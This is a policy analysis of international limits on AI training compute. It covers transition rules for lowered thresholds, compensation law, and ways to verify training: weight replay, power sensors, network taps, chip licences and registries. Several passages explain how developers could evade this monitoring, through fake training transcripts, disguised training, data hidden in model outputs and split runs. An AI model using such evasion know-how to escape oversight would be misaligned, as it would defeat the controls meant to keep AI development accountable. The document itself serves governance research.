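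The statute should specify that computation done before the cut counts towards the new limit. Otherwise, the company could argue that it has a fresh allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP from day 60. It could then train until about day 74 and reach a total of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the limit.

| Transition rule | What happens to the run | FLOP spent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice | Finishes on day 145 | 10²⁶ | Others can start new runs in the meantime |
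| Fresh allowance from the cut | Stops around day 74 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Rewards runs that are already over the limit |
| Freeze on unfinished runs | Stops on day 60 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Leaves a partly trained model above the limit |
| Licence that expires with the cut | Stops on day 60 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Leaves the same partly trained model |
| Standstill from the proposal | Never starts, if the proposal came first | 0 | A failed proposal holds up lawful training |

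A notice period is fair to a company that started training in good faith, but it also encourages developers to rush through new runs before the lower limit takes effect. A developer with about 32,000 H100-equivalents could begin a run on the day of the announcement and reach 10²⁶ FLOP within 90 days. A longer notice period would let developers do the same with smaller clusters.

A standstill would prevent the rush by forbidding developers to start runs above the proposed limit while the central body considers it. Under the Montreal Protocol's timetable, the proposal would have gone out six months before the decision and about four months before the company started its run. The EU's highest court accepted a comparable rule in tax law in 2005, when it held that a Dutch law could in principle apply retroactively from the day of the press release announcing it, because taxpayers might otherwise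 have exploited a loophole before the legislature acted. But a government could use a standstill against foreign competitors by making one proposal after another. So only the technical body should be able to trigger a standstill, and the standstill should end if the proposal fails.

A freeze requires the developer to stop training and save the model's parameters. Under a similar rule proposed by Scher and colleagues, a state that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. A freeze suits their 30-day emergency cuts. If the council refused to extend the cut, the company could resume on day 90 and finish on day 175, a month late, with its model intact. But if the cut became permanent, the company would still have a usable model trained with four times the permitted computation. Inspectors could seal the saved parameters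 to prevent the company from using them or resuming the run.

An expiring licence would give the regulator the clearest legal position. Scher and colleagues would already require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10²² FLOP. The approval could state that it ends if the limit falls below the run's planned compute, so that the company and its lenders know the risk before they spend anything. Article IV in *If Anyone Builds It* is less suitable because it treats 30 days of silence from the authority as consent, unless the authority asks for more time. A developer approved this way would have no document stating when its consent expires.

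The best combination is probably a standstill for new runs and an expiring licence for earlier ones. Ordinary cuts could still include notice for runs that began before the proposal, but an emergency cut could not, because the 90-day notice period would be three times as long as the cut itself.

### A finished model above the new line

A lower limit on training does not make a finished model unlawful. Legislators would have to restrict its use separately, and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act contains examples of both a gradual and an immediate approach. *Article 111* gives companies that placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply with their duties. The Commission's guidelines do not require them to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" data where that is impossible. By contrast, the act's bans on certain uses of AI apply to every system,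 whatever its date (European Commission, 2025).

Whether to restrict an older model should depend on why the central body lowered the limit. If it did so only to compensate for better algorithms, most older models are not a new problem, because they are no more capable than models the new limit still allows. But if it did so because a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP turned out to be dangerous, it would make little sense to forbid new models like it and leave that one on sale.

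Even a routine cut favors the owners of recent models. A company that finished training a 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP model the week before the cut would own one that no competitor could lawfully match, so it would have a good commercial reason to support the cut.

A model can hardly be withdrawn once its parameters are public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released. They concluded that governments could not stop people from using these models but could stop large modifications.

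### Further training of an older model

Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, a tenth of their main limit. Any further training of a model made before the treaty counts as post-training.

Existing laws count modifications in ways that would work badly for a ban. California's SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original total, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a cap used the same method, a hospital could not use even 10²⁰ FLOP to adapt an older model that was already above the limit. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP,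 that threshold is 3 × 10²⁵, three times the new limit. California's earlier SB 1047 bill, which the governor vetoed, would have set the same threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

A separate limit for post-training works better, but the one in the draft needs changes. It applies to each run, so ten successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would add 9 × 10²³ to an older model without a breach. Its wording also covers new models, although according to the commentary it is meant for models that predate the treaty. A developer that used 5 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain a new model and 2 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning would therefore breach the post-training limit while staying well below the main limit of 10²⁴. Lowering the main limit also would not automatically lower the post-training limit.

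The treaty could instead give each older model a lifetime allowance for further training, equal to a tenth of the main limit and lowered whenever that limit is lowered. With a main limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the allowance would be 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who built on another developer's modified version would have to count the computation already added to it against the allowance. That would require records that many publishers of open models do not keep.

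### Several smaller runs combined

A developer could try to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP by training twelve models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and averaging their parameters into one model. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train every merged model, so the result would total about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and breach the limit.

The developer could also keep the twelve models separate and use software to send each question to the most suitable one. The Commission's rule on merging would not cover this. Aguirre defines a measure called "output compute" that includes every model behind an answer, but the limits he proposes apply to training compute and to how fast a model runs. Adding up all twelve runs would probably exaggerate the danger, since models trained separately on similar data learn many of the same things. But if the models share what they learn while they are being trained, they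 are in effect parts of one large run.

A regulator should therefore add runs together when the developer planned to combine them or shared parameters between them. Similarly, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant knew splitting was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year. An AI law could likewise require proof that a developer split a run to avoid the limit, but not that it knew this was an offence.

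### Compensation for a stopped run

By day 60, the company has used 28.8 million chip-hours, which cost about $58 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The chips themselves would have cost about $625 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. The company could still use them to run existing models or train smaller ones, so its strongest claim would be for the abandoned run.

American courts have long been reluctant to award compensation when a safety law makes property less useful. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the owner of a brewery built before the state banned alcohol said that the ban had cut its value from $10,000 to $2,500. The Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because forbidding a harmful use of property is different from taking the property. A licence that the government can withdraw gives a company little extra protection. In 1993 a federal appeals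 court refused compensation to an importer of assault rifles whose permits the government had revoked. Courts could rule differently if the government physically took the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might use its constitutional power to take private property, which requires it to pay the owners, to move chips into monitored facilities.

European courts also protect legitimate expectations, meaning reliance on a specific assurance from the authorities. In 1990 the EU's highest court awarded damages to a company whose Chilean apples were already at sea when the Commission suspended import licences. EU law specifically required the Commission to consider goods in transit, and the Commission had shown no overriding public interest in ignoring them. A developer with a half-finished training run is in a similar position. The government's best defences would be a licence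 that promised nothing beyond the current limit and evidence that finishing the run was dangerous.

That evidence need not amount to proof. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. It accepted that the authorities could act while the risk to human health was still uncertain, but not if the risk was purely hypothetical. The central body should therefore publish its scientific reasons each time it lowers the threshold. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and a company's lawyers would cite that admission to challenge the new limit.

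Governments face the greatest risk of having to pay compensation when they reverse their own decisions. Germany extended the permitted lives of its nuclear power stations in late 2010 and withdrew the extension in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima. In 2016 its constitutional court upheld the phase-out but required compensation for some lost generating rights and for investments made in reliance on the extension. The government agreed in 2021 to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. If a central body raised a compute limit and cut it again a few months later, member states could owe similar compensation.

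Foreign investors might use investment treaties to sue a government before an international tribunal. A Canadian company, Methanex, tried this after California banned a petrol additive, and lost in 2005. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory measure for a public purpose, adopted with due process, normally requires no compensation unless the government had given the investor specific commitments. An AI treaty could bar such claims altogether, much as the Trans-Pacific Partnership lets its members block claims over tobacco controls.

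Governments might still pay some compensation, because a company that expects it has less reason to hide an unfinished run. But if they paid for every stopped run, developers could start runs at public expense whenever a lower limit looked likely. Governments should pay only for runs that developers had declared before anyone proposed the lower limit.

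## Checking training in declared data centres

If governments compensate developers only for declared runs, developers have a reason to declare them, but inspectors still have to check the declarations. Suppose the limit has fallen to 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer plans a run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes 18 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents. The developer rents the chips from a cloud provider with a declared data centre, meaning one whose chips the authorities know about and can monitor.

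### Applying for approval

Article IV of the draft treaty in MIRI's book requires states to report training runs in its regulated range, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, before the runs start. If the limit were 10²⁵ and the range scaled with it, the range would begin at 10²³ and include this run. The developer would file all its training code and an estimate of the total FLOP with the national regulator, which would pass them to the central body. The central body's staff would also get supervised access to the training data, and could refuse the run if that access was inadequate.

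Staff would approve some small changes to the training procedure in advance. Engineers often adjust a run when it becomes unstable, and at $2 per chip-hour, leaving 10,000 rented chips idle during a new 30-day review would cost about $14 million.

Under the draft, an application counts as approved if the central body doesn't respond within 30 days. The body can extend this deadline as often as it likes by giving notice, and a state can appeal against excessive delays. The rule stops officials from blocking a run by ignoring it, but it would work badly just after a cut in the threshold. Suppose the staff can review 100 applications a month and the cut raises the number submitted to 150. Each month, 50 runs would go ahead without review unless the body extended their deadlines, in which case the backlog would keep growing. The treaty could treat silence as approval for runs below a tenth of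 the limit and require written approval above that. The example run, at 63% of the limit, would then need written approval.

During training, the central body could ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. If these showed worrying capabilities, it could pause the run or a whole class of similar runs. Its staff would not be allowed to share what they learned unless they found a violation. Every party would then receive enough information to judge the case.

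The application is a security risk because the code contains the developer's methods. A safer procedure would let officials read the code only on secure machines that the developer's government helps to guard.

### Identifying the customer

Before giving a customer access to the chips, the cloud provider would verify the customer's identity, as a bank does when it opens an account. It would record the company's owners, key staff and purpose, and check that they match the approval. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Ansari considers such checks straightforward for a single provider but difficult to coordinate between several.

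The provider would then count chip-hours. In one proposal that Ansari reviews, providers issue a warning when a customer reaches a fixed fraction of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The example run takes about 4.4 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. But the provider may not know the utilisation, and a customer running the chips at their full rated speed could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.8 million chip-hours. A warning that cautiously assumes full speed would therefore go off during this lawful run. Officials should respond by checking the approval and the monitoring records, not by cutting off the customer.

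A customer might also divide a run between providers so that none of them saw the whole. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are optimistic that providers can detect workloads split or modified to avoid regulation. Providers would probably have to share information to detect them, which is a good reason for the regulator to collect chip-hour totals from all providers. Customer checks don't help when a developer owns its data centre, so inspectors there have to rely on monitoring the chips.

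### What the monitoring has to establish

Inspectors have to find out whether the declared run happened as described, and whether the chips also did something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to answer both questions. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think that each could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

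The table compares the main methods of chip-use verification. The readiness column follows Ansari's ratings where there is one.

| Method | What it can show | What a rival could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots and replay | The declared training took place on these chips | Little, if the replay stays on trusted machines | Needs research |
| Network taps | The data entering and leaving match the declared work | Only digital fingerprints of the data | Designed but untested |
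| Power sensors | Chips declared as idle or serving customers are not training | When the chips are busy and with what kind of work | Coarse metering now, detailed checks in the laboratory |
| On-chip meters and licences | The FLOP used, with a possible cap | Little about the model | Several years away |
| Resident inspectors | Which chips are present and what staff are doing | Potentially code, methods and plans | Available now |

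### Saved weights and replayed training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the best-known technical scheme. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the model parameters (weights) in its memory. It then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data change but does not reveal the data. The developer stores the copy, and the firmware keeps the hash for inspectors. The timing has to be random, or the developer could load a different model just before each snapshot. Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days, which would give about 18,000 snapshots over the example run.

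The developer also keeps a transcript of the run, containing its settings, the training data in order and regular checkpoints. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcript that explains each one. They cannot afford to repeat the whole run, so they replay short segments. Starting from one checkpoint, W₀, they train on the recorded data until they reach the point where the developer saved the next one, W₁. If their own result is W₁′, the segment passes when

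‖W₁ − W₁′‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of parameters. The tolerance ε allows for small rounding differences, which occur even when the same hardware repeats the same calculation.

Suppose the transcript divides the example run into 10,000 equal segments and inspectors replay 100 of them. That takes 1% of the original computation, or a little under two days on 1,000 H100s. If 3% of the segments are false, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Shorter segments each take less computation to replay, but the developer has to store more checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes.

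This calculation assumes that a false segment always fails the test, which nobody can yet guarantee. Researchers have produced fake transcripts that passed earlier versions of such tests, and a state might spend more on a convincing fake than the original run cost. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data before training starts, so that they cannot invent a transcript afterwards. Committing in advance is much harder for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during training.

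*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a newer scheme that lets customers check a company's training in a similar way. It divides the training into blocks that separate machines can check at the same time, inside secure areas of their processors, which would shorten an audit considerably. But the company calculates the hashes itself, so treaty inspectors would still need snapshots from the chips to connect the record to the hardware.

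The replay has to take place on machines that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors supply and operate a small cluster while the developer's side controls the surrounding room. The developer's guards would check everyone who left and limit what the cluster could send out, perhaps to a pass or a fail. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also proposes a data centre that both states have verified, along with specialised monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. If these arrangements worked, an American inspector could confirm the size of a Chinese training run without seeing the model.

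### Power and network traffic

Replaying a declared run doesn't show whether the same chips did anything else. Power use can help, because inspectors can measure it from outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to a single Nvidia H200 and recorded it for 23.4 hours. The detector learned only from permitted work, in which the chip was either idle or running a finished model to answer requests. It flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals in which the chip was training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

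Earlier detectors learned from examples of forbidden training, and they sometimes caught fewer than half the intervals when the disguise was not among those examples. Kimpson's approach avoids that weakness by checking for any departure from declared work. But the models in the experiment had only 168 million parameters, and nobody tried to tune a disguise to evade the detector.

The experiment produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would set off more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, however. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, because a run near the limit has to use many chips at once. But the detector learns what is normal from recordings of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during a recording, the detector may treat training as normal and give no sign that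 anything is wrong. Inspectors therefore need to control the recording session as well as the probe.

This detector suits a data centre that has declared no training. In the example, training is allowed, so inspectors have to compare total chip use with declared use. If the developer kept its 10,000 chips busy for 30 days but declared only the 18-day run, it would have to explain the other 2.8 million chip-hours, enough for another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The comparison depends on the estimate of utilisation. If the chips ran at 50% utilisation instead of 40%, the declared 18 days would produce 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not 6.3 × 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues consider such measurements most useful in the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of undeclared computation does little harm.

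Network taps would make it harder to take the results of a hidden training run out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that intercepts all traffic between the data centre and the outside world. The device sends inspectors hashes of the traffic, while the operator stores the data. Inspectors later pick some of the hashes, and the operator must deliver the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

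Optical splitters, simple parts that copy a light signal, let each side watch the other's equipment without having to trust a processor the other built. This removes one of the hardest problems in a US–China agreement. An important gap is that the answers AI models send to customers could carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a centre with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would close most of this gap. The design still needs a physical test, which the researchers expect to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

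Taps between the chips would reveal more about training, because chips working on the same model exchange data constantly. Baker and colleagues warn that complete coverage would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. Inspectors also couldn't read encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the keys.

### Meters and licences in the chip

A chip could also count its own operations. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat. A stronger design puts thousands of small security circuits on each chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops working properly until it receives a new licence with a valid digital signature. These are called offline licences because the chip can check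 the signature without an internet connection. Ansari says 10,000 of the security circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

Such licences would suit a falling threshold. For the example run, the central body could give each chip a total allowance of 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, released in weekly portions. If an emergency cut came just after a renewal, the 10,000 chips could perform at most about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP before they stopped, assuming the usual 40% utilisation. The other checks would still be needed, because a chip's counter does not show whether its work belongs to one large run or ten small ones.

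Ansari cites an estimate that these chips will take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough of them are in use. Baker and colleagues add that existing chip security has a mixed record and that manufacturers often can't fix hardware flaws after chips leave the factory. Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Governments would also worry about who could switch the chips off. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a separate "guarantee processor" that would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed case. Rival states could review an open design or develop a new one together. If they lacked the trust for that, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. This protects against a hidden flaw in one processor,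 but a bloc could presumably disable the chips by making its own processor's output differ, so the treaty would need a quick way to unlock them.

The hardware can be breakable as long as tampering leaves marks that inspectors could find on a random sample of chips. A state with an advanced laboratory might alter a few chips, but a training run near the limit needs thousands, and Ansari considers it implausible that a state would alter that many one by one. A flaw introduced at the factory is a more serious danger, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

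### Inspectors on site

Human inspectors could start work while the technical tools are still being developed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they could immediately count chips and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave the building. But cameras and counts don't show what the chips are computing, so inspectors would also need access to records and staff.

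*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a much more intrusive system called Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to leading AI companies and could read their internal messages, work logs and code. In the version published by AI Frontiers, they would also work alongside employees and question them. An unapproved run of 10²⁵ FLOP involves engineers, schedules and thousands of busy chips, so it would be hard to hide from inspectors with this much access.

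Harack and colleagues are less optimistic. They rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. The two assessments differ largely because Harack and colleagues assume that states will insist on keeping even military and intelligence work secret, while Whole-Lab Inspection depends on governments giving up much of that secrecy. Leaders might accept this if they feared a disaster within a year or two, but otherwise they would be unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read a leading company's messages.

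Some precautions would make inspections easier to accept. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the host country accompany inspectors throughout their visit. Shavit suggests removing sensitive parts such as storage drives from selected chips and taking the chips to a neutral site, so that inspectors need not enter the data centre. This would protect secrets well but give inspectors no chance to talk to staff. A reasonable plan would begin with resident inspectors and reduce their access to code and messages as trusted clusters and sensors proved reliable.

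### Auditing the finished run

On day 18, the developer reports the final compute total and gives the central body access to the finished model. Staff compare the report with the approval, the provider's chip-hours, the power readings and a sample of replayed segments. They can close the file when the differences fall within the permitted error and the developer has accounted for the remaining chip time.

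A company-wide audit can catch what a check on one run misses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an audit designed for a different rule, under which companies would use a smaller share of their computing to make AI more capable. Each company would log every workload with its user, chip type, hours, and the model or data involved. It would sort the work into categories, estimate how much capacity stood idle, and publish the totals, for example every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

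An audit with an error of that size could show whether a company had cut its research computing from two-thirds of the total to one-fifth, but it would be too imprecise to enforce a strict threshold. For a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 6% of capacity is 6,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 48 days. If the limit fell to 10²⁴ FLOP, those chips could reach it in five days. Inspectors would therefore also need methods that detect individual runs, such as snapshots and power sensors. The audit could still find large blocks of unexplained chip time and help send inspectors to the right building.

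### Recalibrating after a cut

Inspectors would have to check more chips after each cut to the threshold, because smaller runs are harder to find. If a run uses a share x of all the chips, n random inspections miss it with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. A 90% chance of detection takes about 2.3/x inspections. When the run shrinks tenfold, so does x, and the number of inspections needed rises tenfold.

Shavit estimated that catching runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors who each check 1,000 chips. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90% chance of finding a run within 30 days of its end. The other rows below scale this estimate in proportion.

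| Strict threshold (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Chip inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 289 days | 96,000 | 23,000 | 23 |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 9,600 | 232,000 | 232 |
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 960 | 2.3 million | 2,300 |

The real numbers would probably be higher. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, twice as many as Shavit assumed. Shavit's method also guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold, so inspectors who wanted to catch smaller violations would have to double the sample again. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about 9,000 inspectors would have to check almost half the world's AI chips every year. Permanent sensors in every declared facility would then make more sense than random visits.

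Shorter runs also leave less evidence. With one snapshot every ten days, a 29-day run would leave at least one snapshot on about 94% of its chips, but a three-day run would leave one on only 25%. The firmware would have to take snapshots ten times as often to restore the original coverage. Each snapshot pauses a chip, and the others in the run may have to wait for it, so lawful training would become slower and more expensive. To stop a run before it finished, the central body would also have to lower the chip-hour threshold for providers' warnings and inspect more often.

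The approval office would face more work too, because the same chips can complete ten times as many runs if each is a tenth the size. If the lower end of the regulated range fell along with the limit, projects that had never needed permission would have to apply for it. Replaying a fixed percentage of training would not take more computation, though, because the amount needed depends on how much training takes place in total. A hundred small runs need about as much replay as one large run of the same combined size.

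Shavit points out that AI chips also do work such as climate modelling, which snapshots can't easily distinguish from training, so some chips may have to be exempt from monitoring at first. A developer with 1,000 exempt H100s would need 289 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP but only 29 days to reach 10²⁴. If the threshold is cut, the number of exempt chips should therefore fall by the same proportion on the day the cut takes effect.

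Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of declared chips to remain feasible as thresholds fall, but to cost more. Inspectors monitor each chip individually, and if they can't establish what a facility is doing, the authorities can cut its power and check that it stays off. Shutting down a data centre that may be doing lawful work is expensive, and better verification would reduce the need for it. Before each reduction in the threshold, the central body should therefore estimate the extra inspectors and equipment required, and member states should agree to pay for them when they approve the new threshold.

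## Finding computing capacity that has not been declared

Sensors and inspectors can check only the data centres that the authorities know about. A developer planning to exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore do better to use undeclared capacity, meaning AI chips that the authorities don't know of or can't locate. Ten thousand hidden H100s would reach the limit in about 29 days.

In their July 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing forbidden training on monitored chips, steering newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips outside those facilities. They conclude that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden chips will become unmanageable first. A search has to cover every building that might hold chips, whereas monitoring and tracking deal with chips already recorded.

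The study then sorts the measures in eight proposals by which of these problems they address. Four are the ones that give numerical thresholds. The other four are the verification studies by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024) by Wasil and colleagues. The table counts how many kinds of measure each proposal contains.

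| Proposal | Keeping monitored chips within the rules (of 15) | Tracking new chips (of 11) | Finding hidden chips (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Scher and colleagues | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Aguirre | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Wasil and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harack and colleagues | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Baker and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 11 | 6 | 7 |

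A long list of measures isn't necessarily effective. But an agreement with no way to search for undeclared capacity, like the two with a zero in the last column, depends entirely on honest declarations and on tracking that began early enough.

### Following chips from the factory

Keeping track of AI chips from the time they are made is much easier than finding them later, because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

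Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations. The manufacturer would give each chip a serial number and report it. Every later holder, from the packaging plant to the data centre, would confirm receipt, and the registry would normally block transfers out of the monitored system. Inspectors could then compare the serial numbers of the chips in a building with the registry entries, and owners would have to account for any missing chips.

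Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a tracking system to be sufficient today if governments also halt production at any factory that refuses it. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, which could easily be harder to overcome. China, for example, would have to let outsiders track chips leaving the factories where SMIC makes processors for Huawei.

Chip tracking remains fairly effective as the threshold falls because it follows individual chips, whatever the size of the cluster they end up in. A lower threshold does make theft more worthwhile, since 1,000 chips diverted in transit are enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Secret chip factories are not yet a realistic danger. A lower threshold would eventually make them one, but they would still be easier to spot than the data centres they supplied.

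The registry comes too late for chips that companies have already sold. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house only 15% of them, although it looked only for large facilities.

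Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, but a violator would need only 1% of them to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time.

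### Location checks in American law

The US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, in March 2026. The vote came a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

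The Commerce Department could choose among several kinds of check, including audits at the customer's site, certificates from American operators, and a "ping". To ping a chip, a trusted server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 km of the server. A slow connection can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. Developers have demonstrated checks based on this delay using H100s (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*).

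The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

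Even if the Chip Security Act passed, it would give a treaty only part of what it needs. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes the committee's text. Location checks would start up to a year after enactment, and the Commerce Department could choose whether to keep a record of each chip's location and user. The text covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would leave out the large share in American data centres. The checks also can't reach an unplugged chip. The bill sensibly requires a report when a check can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, after reasonable time for repairs. A treaty should require the same report, and an inspection if the chip still doesn't respond.

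The annual US defence bill would require businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December, and the House had not yet voted on it at the time of the report.

### Renting chips in another country

Even a perfect record of where chips are would not show who is using them. For example, a Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia chips can rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that it said was meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

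The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the usual working speed, these would take 38 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and just over a year to reach 10²⁵.

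Two details of the rule would be worth copying in a treaty. It adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one cluster between buildings. It also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. But data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, which is long enough to finish many training runs.

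The rule is a narrow way to limit training, though. It depends on the customer's nationality and not on what the customer trains, so an American company could use the same chips for a run of any size. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers and link them to train one model. The sites might then count as one, but each provider would see only its own share. A treaty registry would therefore need to record the users of large clusters as well as the owners.

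### What shows from outside

A hidden data centre still needs electricity and cooling. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Satellites can photograph this equipment without anyone's permission. Aircraft can photograph it in more detail but need access to the country's airspace, and a search of electricity records needs the utility's cooperation.

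The table shows what a violator would need to finish a forbidden training run in 29 days at each threshold, assuming no special effort to hide the site.

| Strict threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large cooling plant | Yes |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly |
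| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Rarely |
| 10²³ | 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners on a 12-metre container | No |

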